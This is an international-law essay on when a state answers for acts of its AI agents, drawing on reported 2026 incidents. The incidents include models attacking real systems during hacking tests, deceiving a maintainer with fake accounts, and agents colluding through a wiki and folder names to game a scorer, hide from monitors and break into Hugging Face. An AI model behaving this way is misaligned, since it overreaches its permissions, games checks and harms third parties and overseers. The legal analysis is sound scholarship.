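Suppose a private company hosts the agent, and only the company's engineers can stop it. If the contract requires them to stop the agent whenever the ministry asks, little changes, though stopping it may take longer. Without that requirement, the ministry cannot order a stop, and the agent depends on the company's machines. The ministry still pays the company, but its position is much like that of the United States when it paid for the contras' supplies.

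It would be odd to conclude that the company controls the agent instead, since a large hosting company can cut off thousands of customers but usually doesn't know what their agents are doing. Even if the company did control the agent, it is not a state, so the neighbour would still have to connect it to a government. The neighbour would do better to focus on the ministry, which chose the agent's goal and permissions.

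*Treaty-Following AI* mostly leaves aside agents that private actors deploy, but it mentions that states might use deniable agents that private parties nominally operate. If responsibility depended on who held the off switch, a government could easily avoid responsibility by giving the switch to a contractor.

Now suppose the ministry hosts the agent, but the agent can also run elsewhere, for example on servers it rents with the ministry's account. Shutting down the ministry's own machines might no longer stop it. The contras, similarly, could seek support from outside the US government. According to press reports before the ICJ, the State Department let it be known in September 1984 that the administration would "not discourage" private Americans and foreign governments from supporting them.

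An agent that could move to other servers but hasn't still runs on the ministry's power, so its dependence may be complete for the time being. The ICJ likewise accepted that the contras' dependence had changed over time. If the agent moved to servers that the ministry neither paid for nor could reach, its dependence would end. A court might therefore attribute a deletion to the state if it happened before the move, but not if it happened afterwards.

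Marques would avoid this result. He argues that a state which chooses to deploy an AI system for cyber operations is responsible for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, including harm caused by poor testing, safeguards or supervision. If the ministry could have foreseen that its agent would move to other servers, the move would not relieve the state of responsibility. But foreseeability is not a condition of attribution under the Articles on State Responsibility, and it is better suited to deciding whether a state has breached a duty to take care. Marques also relies on the rule that a state is responsible for its own officials and agencies. His argument therefore rests on the conduct of the people who deployed the system, as it does when lawyers treat an agent as a tool, and he does not need to show that anyone could have switched it off.

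## Is a state responsible when its AI agent does something it was not told to do?

Suppose the fisheries ministry had told its agent to stay out of foreign computer systems, and the agent had broken into the neighbour's database and deleted files anyway. The state's responsibility could depend on whether the agent counts as a state organ or a private party. If the break-in counts as the conduct of a state organ, the order makes no difference, because Article 7 attributes an organ's official acts to the state even when the organ disobeys. If the agent counts as a private party, Article 8 applies, and the ministry can argue that the agent was acting neither on its instructions nor under its control.

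### Officials who disobey

The International Law Commission finds the definitive statement of Article 7's rule in the Caire case. Two Mexican officers tried to extort money from Caire, a French national, failed, took him to a local barracks and shot him. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible, even assuming that the officers had exceeded their powers and disobeyed their superiors. It reasoned that they had acted "under cover of their status as officers" and used means available to them only as officers.

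One reason for the rule is the difficulty of proof. When Italy asked Spain for its opinion on a dispute with Peru in 1898, Spain answered that excusing states when their officials disobeyed would "end by authorizing abuse", since there was usually no practical way to prove whether an official had acted on orders. For the same reason, a government cannot escape responsibility by disowning what its official did.

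Orders to an AI agent are easier to trace than orders to an officer. A superior may give an officer an order by word of mouth or with a nod, while an agent's prompts and actions usually leave a written record. But the deploying state holds that record, and the neighbour may be unable to obtain it or check that it is complete, so Spain's argument still has some force.

Article 7 does not cover what officials do as private persons. In the Mallén case, an American police official attacked a Mexican consul twice. The claims commission treated the first attack as a private act and the second as an abuse of his office, and held the United States responsible only for the second. The International Law Commission asks whether the official was acting with apparent authority, so an official's bad motives do not make an act private.

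### Private helpers who go too far

Article 7 does not apply to people who fall under Article 8. For them, the International Law Commission suggests asking whether the unauthorised act "was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it", but it gives no example of either.

Suppose a ministry hires a private pilot to photograph a border river and tells him to stay on its own side. To get a clear picture of one bend, he flies over the neighbour's territory for two minutes. The crossing is incidental to the mission because he made it to take the photographs. If he also lands on the far side, fills the plane with untaxed cigarettes and sells them at home, the smuggling clearly goes beyond the mission.

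However, the Commission also says that a state which gives lawful instructions to private persons does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. The instructions to the pilot were lawful, so the ministry could rely on this comment even for the two-minute flight.

The Commission also treats "incidental" acts inconsistently. In one paragraph it attributes them to the state, but when discussing direction and control it says that a state is not responsible for conduct "only incidentally or peripherally associated" with an operation if that conduct escaped its control. The best way to reconcile the two passages is probably to ask whether the act was a way of doing the job or merely happened during it. The pilot crossed the border to get the pictures, while the smuggling only happened on the same trip.

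Disobedience matters less if the state had effective control. If an official sat beside the pilot and decided the route throughout, the crossing would be the ministry's act even if the pilot ignored a particular instruction. But effective control is hard to prove when an agent acts in seconds and nobody is watching. A claim under Article 8 about a disobedient agent will therefore often depend on whether the act was incidental to the agent's task.

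### How agents depart from their instructions

An agent can go wrong by using harmful means to reach the goal it was given. If the fisheries agent broke in to collect data, copying the database was like the pilot's border crossing and was arguably the state's act even under Article 8. It is harder to call the deletion incidental to collecting data.

An agent can also misread its instructions. Suppose the ministry asks it to clear old records from "the coastal database", meaning the ministry's own, and it wipes a foreign database of the same name. The agent was trying to do what the ministry asked, which suggests the deletion was incidental to its mission. But the ministry's instruction was lawful and the agent carried it out unlawfully, and the Commission says a state does not generally assume that risk. A court would probably look at how easily someone could have read the instruction as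 the agent did. Mačák's view that a state bears the risk of vague instructions does not help much, because it concerns states that wanted to authorise something unlawful.

Finally, an agent might pursue a goal that nobody set, such as taking over the neighbour's servers to run copies of itself, which does not serve the study of fish. Under Article 8, this clearly goes beyond the mission. If the agent is a state organ, a court would have to decide whether it was acting in an official capacity. The test of apparent authority is hard to apply here because an agent that copies itself onto foreign servers may not appear to be acting officially.

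But officials can act privately because they have lives outside their jobs, whereas a ministry's AI agent has no private life or personal grudges. Everything the agent does depends on the computers and accounts that the ministry gave it. This resembles the officers' use of official means in the Caire case, so a court would probably attribute the takeover to the state.

Outsiders can also supply the goal, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The Commission treats the conduct of an official who takes a bribe as unauthorised conduct under Article 7, so the official's state may still be responsible to a third state that suffers harm. An agent that follows planted instructions while using its ministry's accounts is in a similar position, although it was tricked rather than bribed. The analogy fails if the outsider steals a copy of the agent and runs it elsewhere,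 because the agent is then no longer doing the ministry's work in any sense.

The table shows how the result depends on whether the law treats the agent as a tool, an organ or a private party.

| What the agent did | Tool used by officials (Article 4) | State organ (Articles 4 and 7) | Private party (Article 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke into a foreign database to get data for its task | State's act | State's act, even against orders | Arguable, and stronger if the break-in was a way of doing the job |
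| Misread an instruction and wiped the wrong database | State's act | State's act | Arguable, depending partly on the wording |
| Pursued a goal nobody set | Probably the state's act | Probably the state's act | Not the state's act without effective control |
| Followed an outsider's planted instructions | Probably the state's act | Probably the state's act, like that of a bribed official | Not the state's act without effective control |

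The tool column is based on Gaeta's view that a state's use of a system is the state's own act, even if the system does something unintended. Boutin looks for a causal link to human conduct, and would probably have the most doubt about cases where the system pursues a goal that nobody set.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has already had to deal with an agent that attacked strangers. AISI tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and in July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise in which models had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network.

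According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

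UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, though some of the agents' other actions had limited effects outside the exercise.

The institute had neither told the agent to deceive people nor prohibited it from doing so. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise without going outside it. The mistake does not fully explain the agent's conduct, because the agent also went outside the exercise in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. UK AISI concluded that the agent acted to complete its task, so its conduct was a harmful means to an assigned goal.

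Article 4 is the natural basis for attributing the attack to the United Kingdom. The institute is part of a ministry, and its staff chose the model, connected it to the internet and set its task. If the model was their tool, its use was an act of the state. Article 7 is unnecessary on this view. Internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests, so the staff had not exceeded their authority.

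Article 7 would matter if a court treated the model as a state organ. The claimant would then have to show that the model acted in an official capacity, even though it had approached the maintainer under false names and did not appear to be a British official. The better argument would again be the one from Caire, that the model used means the state had given it for official work. The model was also still trying to complete the government's exercise.

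The United Kingdom would have a much better defence if Article 8 applied. The institute had instructed the model to attack a simulated network, and could argue that attacking a stranger's software project was clearly outside that mission. A claimant could answer that the attack was a way of completing the exercise. Effective control would be difficult to prove, because the institute had no live monitoring of the test when the unsanctioned activity took place, between 25 and 28 July. Its general security monitoring eventually detected unusual data leaving the system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

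The institute published an account of the incident and contacted people affected by it. This probably does not amount to adoption under Article 11. A state can adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and regrets, but the International Law Commission requires a clear intention to accept responsibility, and admitting that something happened is not enough.

### Did the United Kingdom breach an obligation?

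Even if the attack was an act of the United Kingdom, it was internationally wrongful only if it breached an international obligation. In its public account, the institute names neither the software project nor the maintainer's country. If everyone affected was in Britain, probably no other state could complain.

If the maintainer was abroad, the most obvious obligation the state might have breached is the one to respect other states' sovereignty. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem takes from the Tallinn Manual two ways to breach it: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or taking over functions that belong inherently to its government. Maintaining a public software project is not normally a government function, and a rejected piece of code seems too minor to infringe a state's territorial integrity.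 Lawyers also disagree about whether the obligation exists as a separate rule, and the British government has argued since 2018 that, for cyber operations, it does not.

Other rules fit even less well. The rule against intervention, which the United States broke in Nicaragua, protects a state's freedom to decide its own affairs, whereas the model pressured a software maintainer. The ban on the use of force requires much more serious effects. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, says that the ban clearly covers operations that physically harm people or property, and that a growing number of states would include virtual harm comparable to such an attack. Even that broader reading would not cover an attempt that did no harm.

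GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. That is a contractual matter between GitHub and the institute. On the published facts, the attack was probably an act of the United Kingdom but not an internationally wrongful one.

The result could easily have been different. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had disabled another state's tax office, that state would have had a serious claim that Britain had interfered with its government functions. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

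### Can the next operator say it was surprised?

Before the incident, the institute had not thought it clearly necessary to tell models with safety training to leave outsiders alone. Another government would now find it hard to say the same. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, though it usually said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope.

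The researchers then told the model not to attack, in a new section of the summary. It still attacked in three of 25 samples. They point out that an operator would normally put such an instruction in its own prompt, where it might work better. If the model were a state organ, those three attacks would be the state's acts under Article 7, just like the others. Under Article 8, the state could use the instruction as evidence that the model had acted outside its mission.

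Most of the other models the researchers tested also often attacked in situations where the models themselves said an attack would cause harm. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this newer OpenAI model took unsanctioned actions more often than two of its predecessors. Outside simulations, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and one reportedly hacked an Australian government website.

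Such evidence is relevant to whether a state took reasonable care, but attributing an organ's conduct to the state does not depend on foreseeability. The evidence may also help distinguish official from private conduct. The International Law Commission says that a claimant may not need to make that distinction if the conduct keeps happening, because the state should by then have known about the problem and acted to stop it. If an agent repeatedly breaks into systems and a government keeps using it, the government will have a weak argument that the next break-in was private conduct.

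### If a state had run Anthropic's tests

The operators in the AISI test knew that the model could reach the internet, but those in Anthropic's own incidents thought that their models could not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, and Anthropic had explained in July that the task was open-ended and prescribed no method.

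The four incidents were quite different:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, because they had similar names. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties, wrongly concluding that it was on a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised that the systems were real.
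- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic has assessed this case only preliminarily.

Anthropic is a private company, and nothing suggests that a government instructed or controlled these tests. But suppose a defence ministry had run them with its own staff, and the systems were in a neighbouring state.

On the tool view, all four break-ins would be the ministry's acts under Article 4, even though the staff believed the network was closed. If soldiers on an exercise fire shells they believe are blanks, and the shells land across the border, their army has still fired them. The break-ins would also be the ministry's acts under Articles 4 and 7 if the models counted as state organs, since each model broke in to complete a task the ministry had set.

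Under Article 8, the ministry would have a strong argument that it instructed the models to attack only a fictional target. The argument would be strongest for Mythos 5, which went far beyond the assigned machine and attacked systems never mentioned in the exercise. A neighbour could argue that publishing the package was still a way of completing the task, but calling it "incidental" to the task would require a very broad reading of that word.

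The ministry's position would be weaker in the Opus 4.7 case. The model attacked a company with a name similar to its assigned target's, and the ministry had not told it which systems were off limits, so the ministry's incomplete instructions arguably contributed to the mistake. The ministry could reply that its instruction and purpose were both lawful, and that the model never checked whether it had permission.

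The research model stopped on its own, but this would not undo its earlier break-ins, though it might reduce the harm and therefore the reparation. It would also be poor evidence that the ministry had the model under control, because when Anthropic reran parts of the incident, the model usually continued its attack. In the case of Opus 4.6, a ministry that gave the model no way to abandon its task would have a weak basis for objecting that the model continued.

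None of the incidents is a good test of the case where an AI agent pursues a goal that nobody set, because the company found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the exercises they were given.

In the real incidents, one outside partner had built all the evaluations. If such a company had built and run the exercise for the ministry, the ministry could argue that it gave a contractor lawful instructions and the contractor made a mistake. Unless the company was exercising governmental authority under Article 5, this would be a good defence to attribution, but not to a claim that the ministry itself had failed to take care.

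### Does it matter that nobody intended it?

The neighbour could more plausibly claim a breach here than in the AISI case, because the models entered working systems and one deleted records. Deleting a company's files falls far short of an armed attack, but it might violate an obligation to respect the neighbour's sovereignty, if such an obligation exists and the effects were serious enough.

The ministry would presumably reply that it had not meant to do anything abroad. Van Benthem considers a similar case, in which a state uses AI to defend itself and the system interferes with another state without its operators' knowledge. This may be a breach, depending on whether the obligation to respect sovereignty requires intent. Buchan examines whether the ban on the use of force requires intent. In one of his examples, a state sends a drone to kill a terrorist, and the drone kills a civilian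 because its facial recognition fails.

These questions concern breach, so they are easier to handle than they would be under attribution. A court can find that the drone strike was the state's act and then ask whether the rule forbids mistakes. An article on the International Law Blog (2026) argues that AI will shift the second question from intentions towards effects, because a mental state is hard, and sometimes impossible, to establish when an opaque system has made the decision.

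Anthropic's experience illustrates how hard it is to establish what an AI agent believed. In July the company said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards this conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and it regretted relying on what they said they believed. A court deciding whether an agent made an honest mistake would face the same difficulty, with lawyers on both sides quoting from the agent's log, so it would do better to ask what the officials knew.

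### Is this too harsh on states?

Under these rules, a state can test an AI agent for months, forbid it to enter foreign systems and still be responsible if the agent enters them anyway. This seems especially unfair because a state that gives the same lawful instructions to a private contractor is not generally responsible if the contractor breaks the law.

The comparison with a contractor helps the ministry less than it seems to. Unlike an AI agent, a contractor is a separate legal person who can refuse the job and can be sued or prosecuted for doing it badly. If the ministry is not responsible for the agent's acts, the neighbour cannot seek redress from the agent instead.

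Autonomy could also become an excuse. If a state were responsible only for what it told its agent to do, it could reduce its responsibility by telling the agent less. Giving the agent a vague goal and a wide choice of methods would be legally safer for the state than giving it careful instructions, but more dangerous for everyone else. States accused of wrongdoing already often plead misunderstanding, misidentification or operational error, according to the International Law Blog. Such a plea would be easy to make and hard to disprove if nobody could fully explain the agent's behaviour. Spain's warning about authorising abuse applies here almost unchanged.

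The word "unforeseeable" is also ambiguous. Perhaps nobody at the ministry could have predicted that its agent would enter that database that afternoon, but anyone who gives an agent a difficult goal, internet access and no clear limits can predict that it may do something unwelcome. Buchan quotes a description of learning systems as "unpredictable by design", and a state that chooses such a system for its advantages can reasonably be expected to bear the consequences.

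International law can treat an accident leniently and still attribute it to the state. Some obligations require only reasonable care, and careful testing of an AI agent would help show that the state had met them. Even the ban on force may allow for some mistakes. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that it might not be responsible if the crew had mistakenly believed they were under attack, and several other governments seemed to agree.

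Article 23 of the Articles on State Responsibility also excuses a state when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. But a state cannot use this defence if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had assumed the risk. A government that deliberately connected an agent to the internet would struggle to rule out either exception. The defence might be stronger if a foreign intelligence service had sabotaged a government's well-protected agent.

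In the remaining cases, the obligation makes no allowance for care and no defence applies, so even a careful government may have to pay compensation if it is unlucky. This is harsh, but otherwise the loss would fall on a neighbouring state that did not choose the agent or benefit from it.

Strict responsibility could also discourage governments from admitting what their agents have done. The AI Security Institute published its mistakes within about a week of discovering them, and other governments can learn from its account. It might have been less forthcoming if the malicious code had done serious damage abroad and another state would probably use the account in a claim. Responsibility for misconduct by soldiers and police could discourage disclosure in the same way, but states accepted that responsibility long ago.

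## Does overall control fit large teams of agents better?

Suppose the fisheries ministry now runs a team of agents instead of just one. An official tells a coordinating agent to collect data on fish stocks from public sources. The coordinating agent divides the work among other agents, some of which recruit more, and one of the agents breaks into the neighbouring state's database. If a court treats the agents as separate parties, the neighbour would have to prove that the ministry had effective control of the operation in which the break-in happened. Overall control looks easier to prove, because the neighbour would only have to show that the ministry supported an organised group and had a role in organising, coordinating or planning its activity in general.

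### How delegation chains weaken effective control

An instruction can change as agents pass it on. The official said "from public sources", but the coordinating agent might ask another agent for everything it can find on coastal stocks, and that agent might ask a third for the neighbour's unpublished figures. The third agent might then break in to get them without disobeying its instructions.

Small losses add up. As an illustration, assume that each hand-over preserves the official's limit 95% of the time, and that the hand-overs are independent of each other. The chance that the limit survives is then 0.95 raised to the power of the number of hand-overs:

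| Hand-overs | Chance that the limit survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

The 95% figure is invented, and real hand-overs are unlikely to be independent. Agents running on the same model may all misread an instruction in the same way, while a system that copies the official's original prompt to every agent may lose very little. But the length of the chain matters legally, because an instruction has to relate to the conduct complained of. After ten hand-overs, the neighbour may be able to show what the official asked for and what the last agent did, but have no evidence connecting the two.

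A team can also divide a wrong into steps that look minor on their own. One agent finds a password on a public web page, another checks that it works, and others copy the database and delete it. Approving the search for passwords does not give an official control over the deletion. This division would matter little if an official closely supervised the whole operation, but a ministry that uses a large team of agents probably does so because its officials can't supervise that much work.

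The evidence is also split among several parties. The neighbour's servers record the break-in, the company that hosts the AI model has the prompts, and a cloud company may have the programs the agents ran. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, point out that a victim can see an agent's actions but not the account behind them. The model's vendor has logs for every account but no efficient way to find the session that caused the harm. To prove effective control, the neighbour would need the vendor's and the ministry's records as well as its own.

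### The German website and the Hugging Face break-in

In two incidents in 2026, agents formed teams that nobody had planned. The company OpenAI ran the agents in both incidents, and nothing suggests that a state instructed or controlled them.

In the spring, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. They used it as a message board for about two months, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tests, hack systems and hide from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others. Fortune (2026) later reported that researchers had found traces of agents on more websites. Those agents had permission to use the web,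 so they did not have to escape from anything to reach those sites.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, did have to escape. The best account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the other at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In July OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work in isolation.

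Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck discovered that they could leave messages in the folder names of a shared software store. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

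The agents soon worked out how to calculate the answers without breaking into their targets, but wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. The next day it made Hugging Face's servers disclose files, another agent reproduced the method, and an agent called JAN183411 ran commands on the servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

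This is a good example of a wrong divided among many agents, but not of an instruction getting lost, because the agents remembered that they were supposed to use only the specified flaw. They discussed this limit at length and tried to get round it, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. Hundreds switched to the attack, hoping it would help them fool the scorer, after another agent posted a working way into Hugging Face's servers.

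### Were the agents an organised group?

The Yugoslavia tribunal applied overall control only to organised groups, because members of such a group normally follow its rules and obey its leader. A team that a ministry sets up on purpose could easily have these features. The agents on OpenAI's message board are a harder case:

| Feature | Armed group | Team a ministry sets up | Agents on the message board |
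|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Units and ranks | Roles that officials assign | Roles, mailboxes and rules that the agents developed |
| Hierarchy | A commander whom members normally obey | A coordinating agent that directs the others | Several coordinators, whose requests other agents could refuse |
| Common purpose | Winning a war | The ministry's goal | Fooling the scorer |
| Shared support | Money and weapons from a state | The ministry's model, computers and tools | OpenAI's models, computers and tools |

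The board had some hierarchy. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by its budget, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, Wijk and colleagues found that nine had received work from it, sometimes through other agents. The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as calling a "hold" or a "veto". One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, but asked the board first and dropped the plan when another agent vetoed it. But another agent, with a riskier plan, allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead.

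Most agents do not seem to have joined the attack because a leader told them to. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. Sharing a goal does not by itself make people an organised group, as a riot shows. Still, the agents had coordinators, specialised roles and rules that they often followed, so a court could reasonably find that they were an organised group by 11 July. That finding would be harder to make for the evening of 8 July, when agents were mostly asking strangers for help.

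### Who organised the team?

The claimant must also prove the state's role in the group's work. A state would organise a team of AI agents by assigning roles, deciding which agents can direct others and giving them a way to communicate. It would coordinate the team by dividing tasks or settling conflicts during the work. Planning would include writing a strategy for the agents to carry out, even if they chose the details.

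Supplying the model and computing power is more like giving a militia money and rifles, which is not enough for overall control. Training the model probably counts as support too, since the tribunal treated the training of fighters that way. How training is classified matters because OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to collaborate with other agents. The company also found that agents had learned to use improvised channels during training, which had reinforced the behaviour. A claimant could argue that a developer that rewards agents for organising themselves has helped to organise them. That argument would be much stronger if the developer had known what it was rewarding, but OpenAI says it discovered the pattern only afterwards.

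When agents organise themselves, their rules and coordinators therefore make them look more like an organised group, which helps a claimant with one part of the test. The other part becomes harder to meet because the state did not create that organisation. The agents resemble recruits whom a government armed and housed separately, and who then formed a militia without telling it.

The government's position would be worse if it found out and let them continue. On 27 June, OpenAI staff investigating an alert discovered that agents in an earlier run were using the software store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage, the company wiped the store and blocked some of the ways in, then resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says its leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. If a ministry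 had done the same, it would look like carelessness. If officials had restarted the test to see what the agents could do together, that would be closer to organising the team.

Overall control is also easier to apply when one organisation runs the whole team. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. They warn that interactions between different organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. If three states each organised their own agents, and those agents worked together on a shared platform, perhaps no state would have organised the whole team.

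### If a state had run the test

Suppose a defence ministry had run ExploitGym with its own staff, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face in another state. If the agents were tools, the break-in would be the ministry's act and no control test would be needed. The table compares the results if a court instead treated the agents as a separate group. In the last column, officials have also set up the message board and appointed a coordinating agent to direct the others, but they still don't know about the attack.

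| Test | On the July facts | If officials had organised the team |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | No | No |
| Effective control | No | Probably not |
| Overall control | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Complete dependence | Arguable | Arguable, and somewhat stronger |

The ministry would have a strong defence to a claim of effective control. Hugging Face had shut the remaining agents out by 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July. Many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues think that an external process probably killed them. But nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack, so this was not a decision to end it, and stopping part of an operation by accident does not amount to controlling it.

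The ministry probably would not meet the standard for overall control, because it had supported the group without helping to organise it. Launching thousands of agents at once made the team possible, but the ministry had meant to keep them apart. The neighbour could reply that the group's activity was the ministry's test itself, which officials had planned. This seems too generous, since it treats a plan for separate exercises as a plan for a joint attack.

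Complete dependence raises more questions here than it did for a single agent. The agents needed the ministry's computers, which helps the neighbour's case. But some of them deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and one coordinator had other agents recruit volunteers that were running out of budget. An agent that gives up its assigned task for other agents looks independent in much the same way as the Bosnian Serb leaders did when they disagreed with Belgrade. However, most of these volunteers concluded that they had little chance of passing anyway, and their shared aim was still to pass the ministry's test.

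Overall control therefore works best for teams that a state has deliberately organised. If state officials also run such a team, the tool view gives the same result more simply. Overall control would make more difference when a private contractor runs the agents. Suppose the fisheries ministry pays a company to track fishing boats and helps design how the company's agents divide up the work. One of the agents then hacks a foreign harbour authority to get ships' positions. If the company and its agents count as an organised group, the hack is the ministry's act under overall control, but not under effective control, because the ministry had no part in that operation. Overall control would thus make it harder for governments to avoid responsibility by hiring contractors. But the International Court of Justice has rejected the test for state responsibility, so the foreign state could not rely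 on it there.

### Does overall control attribute too much?

The harbour example also shows why the Court rejected the overall control test. The ministry helped design a lawful tracking project, but the test would make it responsible for a hack it neither wanted nor knew about, and for everything else the group did, however large the group became.

The objection to applying overall control to a militia is that a state should not answer for what other people freely chose to do. This objection is weaker when the state created every agent in a team, because no other person made the choice. But it applies again when the team includes agents from a contractor or from strangers, which are the cases where overall control would add something to the tool view.

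The problem is worse when outside agents can join the team. Suppose a state tells 50 agents to coordinate through a public wiki, and 1,000 agents belonging to other operators join them. If they all count as one group, the state might be responsible for hundreds of agents it didn't know about. A court could limit the group to agents that accept assignments from the state's coordinator, but it would have to work out which ones did. On OpenAI's message board, any agent could post under any name. One accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that nobody had intended. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

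A court would also have to decide how to treat members that held back. At least one agent saw the attack on Hugging Face, described it as malicious and refused to take part. Under overall control, the state would still be responsible for what the other members did, despite that agent's refusal.

### Tracing agents to their operator

Before applying any of these tests, a claimant has to find out who ran the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from its logs, according to the law firm Steptoe. The companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents only after OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A government that wanted to hide its involvement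 would not have come forward as OpenAI did.

Chocron and colleagues propose a faster way to trace an agent. An authorised body, such as the police, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it, for example an unusual reference code in a support message. It then asks the model's vendor to search its logs for that content within a short period. A match identifies the session and the account that paid for it. An operator might filter out odd codes, so the researchers also use combinations of features, such as a web page's subject and layout, that the agent would do its job worse without.

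Chocron and colleagues call this "agent attribution", but finding an account does not settle whether an act is attributable to a state. The account may belong to a front company, and the neighbour would still have to connect that company to a government. The method also requires the agent to read the planted content, so it is of little use once an attack is over. With a large team, it might identify one agent's account without showing who organised the rest.

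Investigators also try to identify attackers by their habits, but AI agents can imitate those. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had one AI model imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea. The model broke into a simulated company network in all ten attempts but never took over a simulated military one. In the successful attacks, 55–80% of the techniques it used appeared in the published profile of the group it was imitating. The researchers conclude that technique is no longer a reliable guide to who is behind an attack. That conclusion is a little too strong, because they had given the model those profiles and did not test whether experienced investigators would be fooled. Several of them also work for a company that develops AI hacking tools. Still, a state accused on the basis of technique alone can now argue more credibly that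 someone else imitated its hackers.

Even the operator's own records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found faked actions in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 agent transcripts they reviewed. The faking was small in scale and meant to deceive the scorer rather than human investigators, but a government's lawyers could still use it to challenge the records. There was also so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI systems, which made mistakes in their analysis. They used about $400,000 worth of AI processing in six days.

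Overall control would reduce this burden somewhat. A neighbour could focus on proving how officials had set up the team, perhaps from a few configuration files, instead of following one break-in through 70,000 messages. But the deploying state would hold those files, and the International Court of Justice can ask a state for documents but cannot force it to produce them. If the agents ran on a commercial service, the vendor's logs would be a useful substitute. The tracing method that Chocron and colleagues propose does not cover models that operators run on their own machines, and a government would probably run its agents that way if it wanted to be able to deny involvement.

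## Can any legal test of control show that humans have lost control?

Courts use the effective control and overall control tests to decide whose act something was. A finding that a state did not control its agents does not show that nobody did. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States lacked effective control over the contras' abuses, but the contras were still under human control because they had their own commanders. A finding of no control can also mean merely that the claimant could not prove its case.

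### Runaway agents and obedient ones

An agent's act may or may not belong to a state, and humans may or may not be able to steer or stop the agent. All four combinations are possible:

| | Someone can steer or stop the agent | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **A state's act** | An army officer checks and approves each target that a military agent proposes | A ministry's agent copies itself onto foreign servers that its officials cannot reach |
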